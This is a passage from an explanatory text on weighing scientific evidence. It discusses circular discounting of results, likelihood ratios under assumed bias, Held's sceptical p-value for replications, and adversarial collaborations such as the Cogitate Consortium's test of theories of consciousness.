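Every scientist in the model gathers data competently and reports it honestly, so ignoring a colleague can only waste good evidence. The model therefore can't show whether mistrust does more harm than good when some researchers are careless or dishonest. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the tobacco companies' research committee, which selectively shared misleading results. They also describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which one researcher is permanently biased, and the others do better if they can learn to discount sources whose results look implausible.

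### When discounting is circular

O'Connor and Weatherall use the example of Uncle Matt to defend judging people's evidence by their beliefs. Uncle Matt claims to have documents proving that Hillary Clinton had 46 journalists killed. His niece doubts the documents because she knows he also believes that quartz in the ground will align her aura. Her doubt is reasonable, but she bases it on his views about a different subject. The scientists in the model know only that a colleague disagrees with them about treatment B, the question the colleague's evidence is supposed to help answer.

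Discounting a finding is circular when the reader's only reason to distrust it is that it conflicts with what they already believe. Suppose a reader gives the gratitude hypothesis a 10% chance and, before seeing the results, would have given a positive study with this design a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result should raise the reader's belief to 25%. But suppose the reader decides that the psychologist must have made a mistake, because gratitude doesn't make people generous. If the reader cuts the ratio to 1.2 for that reason, belief rises only to 12%. The reader has counted the same doubt twice, in both the prior and the likelihood ratio.

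A surprising result can still be a good reason to trust its source less. In Bovens and Hartmann's model of partly reliable witnesses, a single improbable report lowers trust in the source even as it raises belief in the claim. The reader can fairly apply that lower trust to the psychologist's *other* findings, but applying it again to the gratitude study would count the result's improbability twice.

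Readers can test themselves by asking whether they would have accepted the same study if it had found no effect. A stricter check is to judge the method before learning the result, as journals do with Registered Reports.

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists could instead become wary of sources whose data persistently differ from most others'. This wouldn't divide a community by belief, and it would catch a single dishonest laboratory. It would fail if most laboratories shared an error, because any that avoided it would look unreliable.

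### Separating the evidence from the prior

Researchers can prevent some of this confusion by reporting a likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own priors. A ratio of 3 moves one reader from 10% to 25%, as before, and another from 40% to 67%. They still disagree about whether the claim is probably true, but both have gained 4.8 decibels of evidence and agree about the study. If they also disagree about the ratio, they at least know that they are arguing about the researchers as well as the claim.

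The ratio depends on how much bias researchers assume, so they should state that assumption and show how the conclusion changes with it. The table does this for a positive finding from a study with 95% power and a 5% significance level. Bias is again the share of negative results that researchers turn into positive ones.

| Bias | Belief starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 50% |
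|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 74% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 55% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 44% | 65% |

A reader who starts at 50% should think the claim is probably true at every level of bias shown. One who starts at 30% should think so only if bias is below about 0.38, and can investigate whether it is, for instance by comparing the field's preregistered plans with its published papers. Readers still have to judge which row to use, but showing the whole table prevents an author from choosing one without saying so.

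### The sceptical p-value

Another approach is to calculate how skeptical someone would have to be to find a result unconvincing. Held (2018), in *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies*, used this idea to judge replications. His method imagines a skeptic whose prior is a normal distribution centered on zero, meaning that the skeptic expects little or no effect. It then finds the prior that is just narrow enough for the original result to stop being significant when combined with it. If the original 95% confidence interval runs from *L* to *U*, this skeptic is 95% sure that the effect lies within

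(*U* − *L*)² ÷ (4√(*UL*))

of zero, in either direction. The replication then has to show that the skeptic's prior was unrealistic.

In Held's example, the original study found an effect of 0.57, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.89 (p = 0.0005). To doubt it, a skeptic would have to be 95% sure that the effect was smaller than 0.22. The replication found 0.33 (p = 0.046). That is outside the skeptic's range, but the estimate is so imprecise that a result at least that far from zero would occur about 10% of the time if the skeptic's prior were right. By Held's standard, the replication therefore fails at the 5% level, although both studies were significant.

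The *sceptical p-value* is the lowest level at which the replication would succeed, which is 0.083 here. It comes from solving

(*t*ₒ² ÷ *z*² − 1) × (*t*ᵣ² ÷ *z*² − 1) = *c*

for *z* and converting *z* to a p-value in the usual way. Here *t*ₒ and *t*ᵣ are the original and replication estimates divided by their standard errors, and *c* is the original squared standard error divided by the replication's.

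The gratitude study does worse. Its original difference was 90 cents with 100 students per group, which gives a *t*ₒ² of 4.5. The replication that found 45 cents with 400 per group also has a *t*ᵣ² of 4.5, and *c* is 4. This makes *z*² 1.5 and the sceptical p-value 0.22. The original result was so weak that even a skeptic who allowed for effects of up to $2.01 would have found it unconvincing, and a replication effect of 45 cents would not surprise that skeptic.

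Held's measure therefore penalizes weak original studies and shrinking effects. The usual test, which checks whether the replication is significant in the same direction as the original, doesn't account for either. If a replication has the same sample size and result as the original, the sceptical p-value will be below 0.05 only if the original p-value was below about 0.0056. That is close to 0.005, the threshold that separated findings that mostly replicated from those that mostly didn't in the data Gordon and colleagues pooled.

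But the sceptical p-value can mislead someone who only wants to know whether the effect is real. Suppose a third team runs the gratitude experiment with 4,000 students per group and again finds a difference of 45 cents. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a billion tries, yet the sceptical p-value is still 0.19, because the original study was weak. This reader can rely on the large replication and ignore the original. The calculation accounts only for random error, so a reader who suspects p-hacking or a flaw shared by the studies has to adjust for it separately.

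*The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) develops the method further by comparing how well a skeptic and an advocate would have predicted the replication. The skeptic's prior is just strong enough to make the original result unconvincing, while the advocate believed the original result. This comes closer to testing which of two real opponents was right.

### Adversarial collaboration

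In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who expect opposite results design a study together. They agree on the method and on what each result would mean before anyone sees the data, so the side whose prediction fails will find it harder to fault the study afterwards. Schlitz and Wiseman's staring experiments were an early example, and the Transparent Psi Project used a panel of believers and skeptics in a similar way.

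O'Connor and Weatherall propose a related remedy for the Lyme dispute, in which a neutral group reviews the evidence. In their model with *m* at 2, scientists with beliefs of 10% and 90% ignore each other, but both will listen to someone at 50%. But a neutral scientist who finds good evidence for treatment B will start to believe in it, and may then lose the skeptics' trust. Having opponents approve a method in advance doesn't require anyone to stay neutral.

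The Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness this way in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely to other areas. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is the way a system's parts act on one another as a whole. The theory's supporters locate consciousness mainly toward the back of the brain.

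Supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither preregistered the experiment, the predictions on which the theories differed, and how they would interpret each outcome. The neutral researchers ran the experiment, showing 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and, in some patients with epilepsy, with electrodes that doctors had already implanted.

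| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what someone sees | The back of the brain is enough | The front should reveal it too | The front revealed the type of picture but little about some details, such as which way a face was turned |
| While the picture is on screen | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it vanishes | Activity at the back lasted; the front's second response was mostly missing |
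| How areas synchronize | Areas at the back stay synchronized | The front briefly synchronizes with visual areas | No lasting synchronization at the back; some between the front and visual areas |

Some of each theory's predictions were correct, but at least one that its supporters had considered important failed. The missing synchronization challenges integrated information theory's claim that connections within the back of the brain determine what a person experiences. The missing second response challenges workspace theory, which holds that the front of the brain should update when the contents of consciousness change.

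Neither side gave up its theory, and each has a possible reply. Doctors had placed the electrodes where patients needed them, so there may have been too few in the right areas to detect synchronization. People may have paid little attention to the moment a picture vanished, since the task didn't require it. Both replies are specific enough to test in new experiments, but the supporters could have raised these problems when they approved the design.

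The collaboration settled what happened in the experiment, and nobody could dismiss the results by saying that the other side had chosen the test. But the two sides had agreed on predictions without agreeing on their probabilities, so they could still disagree about how much each failure should count. Suppose a supporter is 80% confident in integrated information theory and accepts beforehand that there is a 20% chance of not finding the synchronization if the theory is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. Not finding it should reduce that confidence to 50%. If the supporter decides afterwards that poor electrode coverage made a miss 60% likely even if the theory is right, confidence falls only to 75%. The consortium called for a more quantitative way of testing theories.

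Opponents of a theory can also object that the experiment tested the wrong part of it. In September 2023, three months after the consortium first presented its results in public, 124 researchers signed an open letter titled *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience*. They argued that the predictions had little to do with the theory's central claims, some of which imply that very simple systems could be conscious. No experiment on where and when the human brain responds to pictures can test that implication directly. Someone who finds the implication absurd will start with a very low prior for the theory. A few successful predictions about brain activity would do little to raise that prior, since other theories might make the same predictions.
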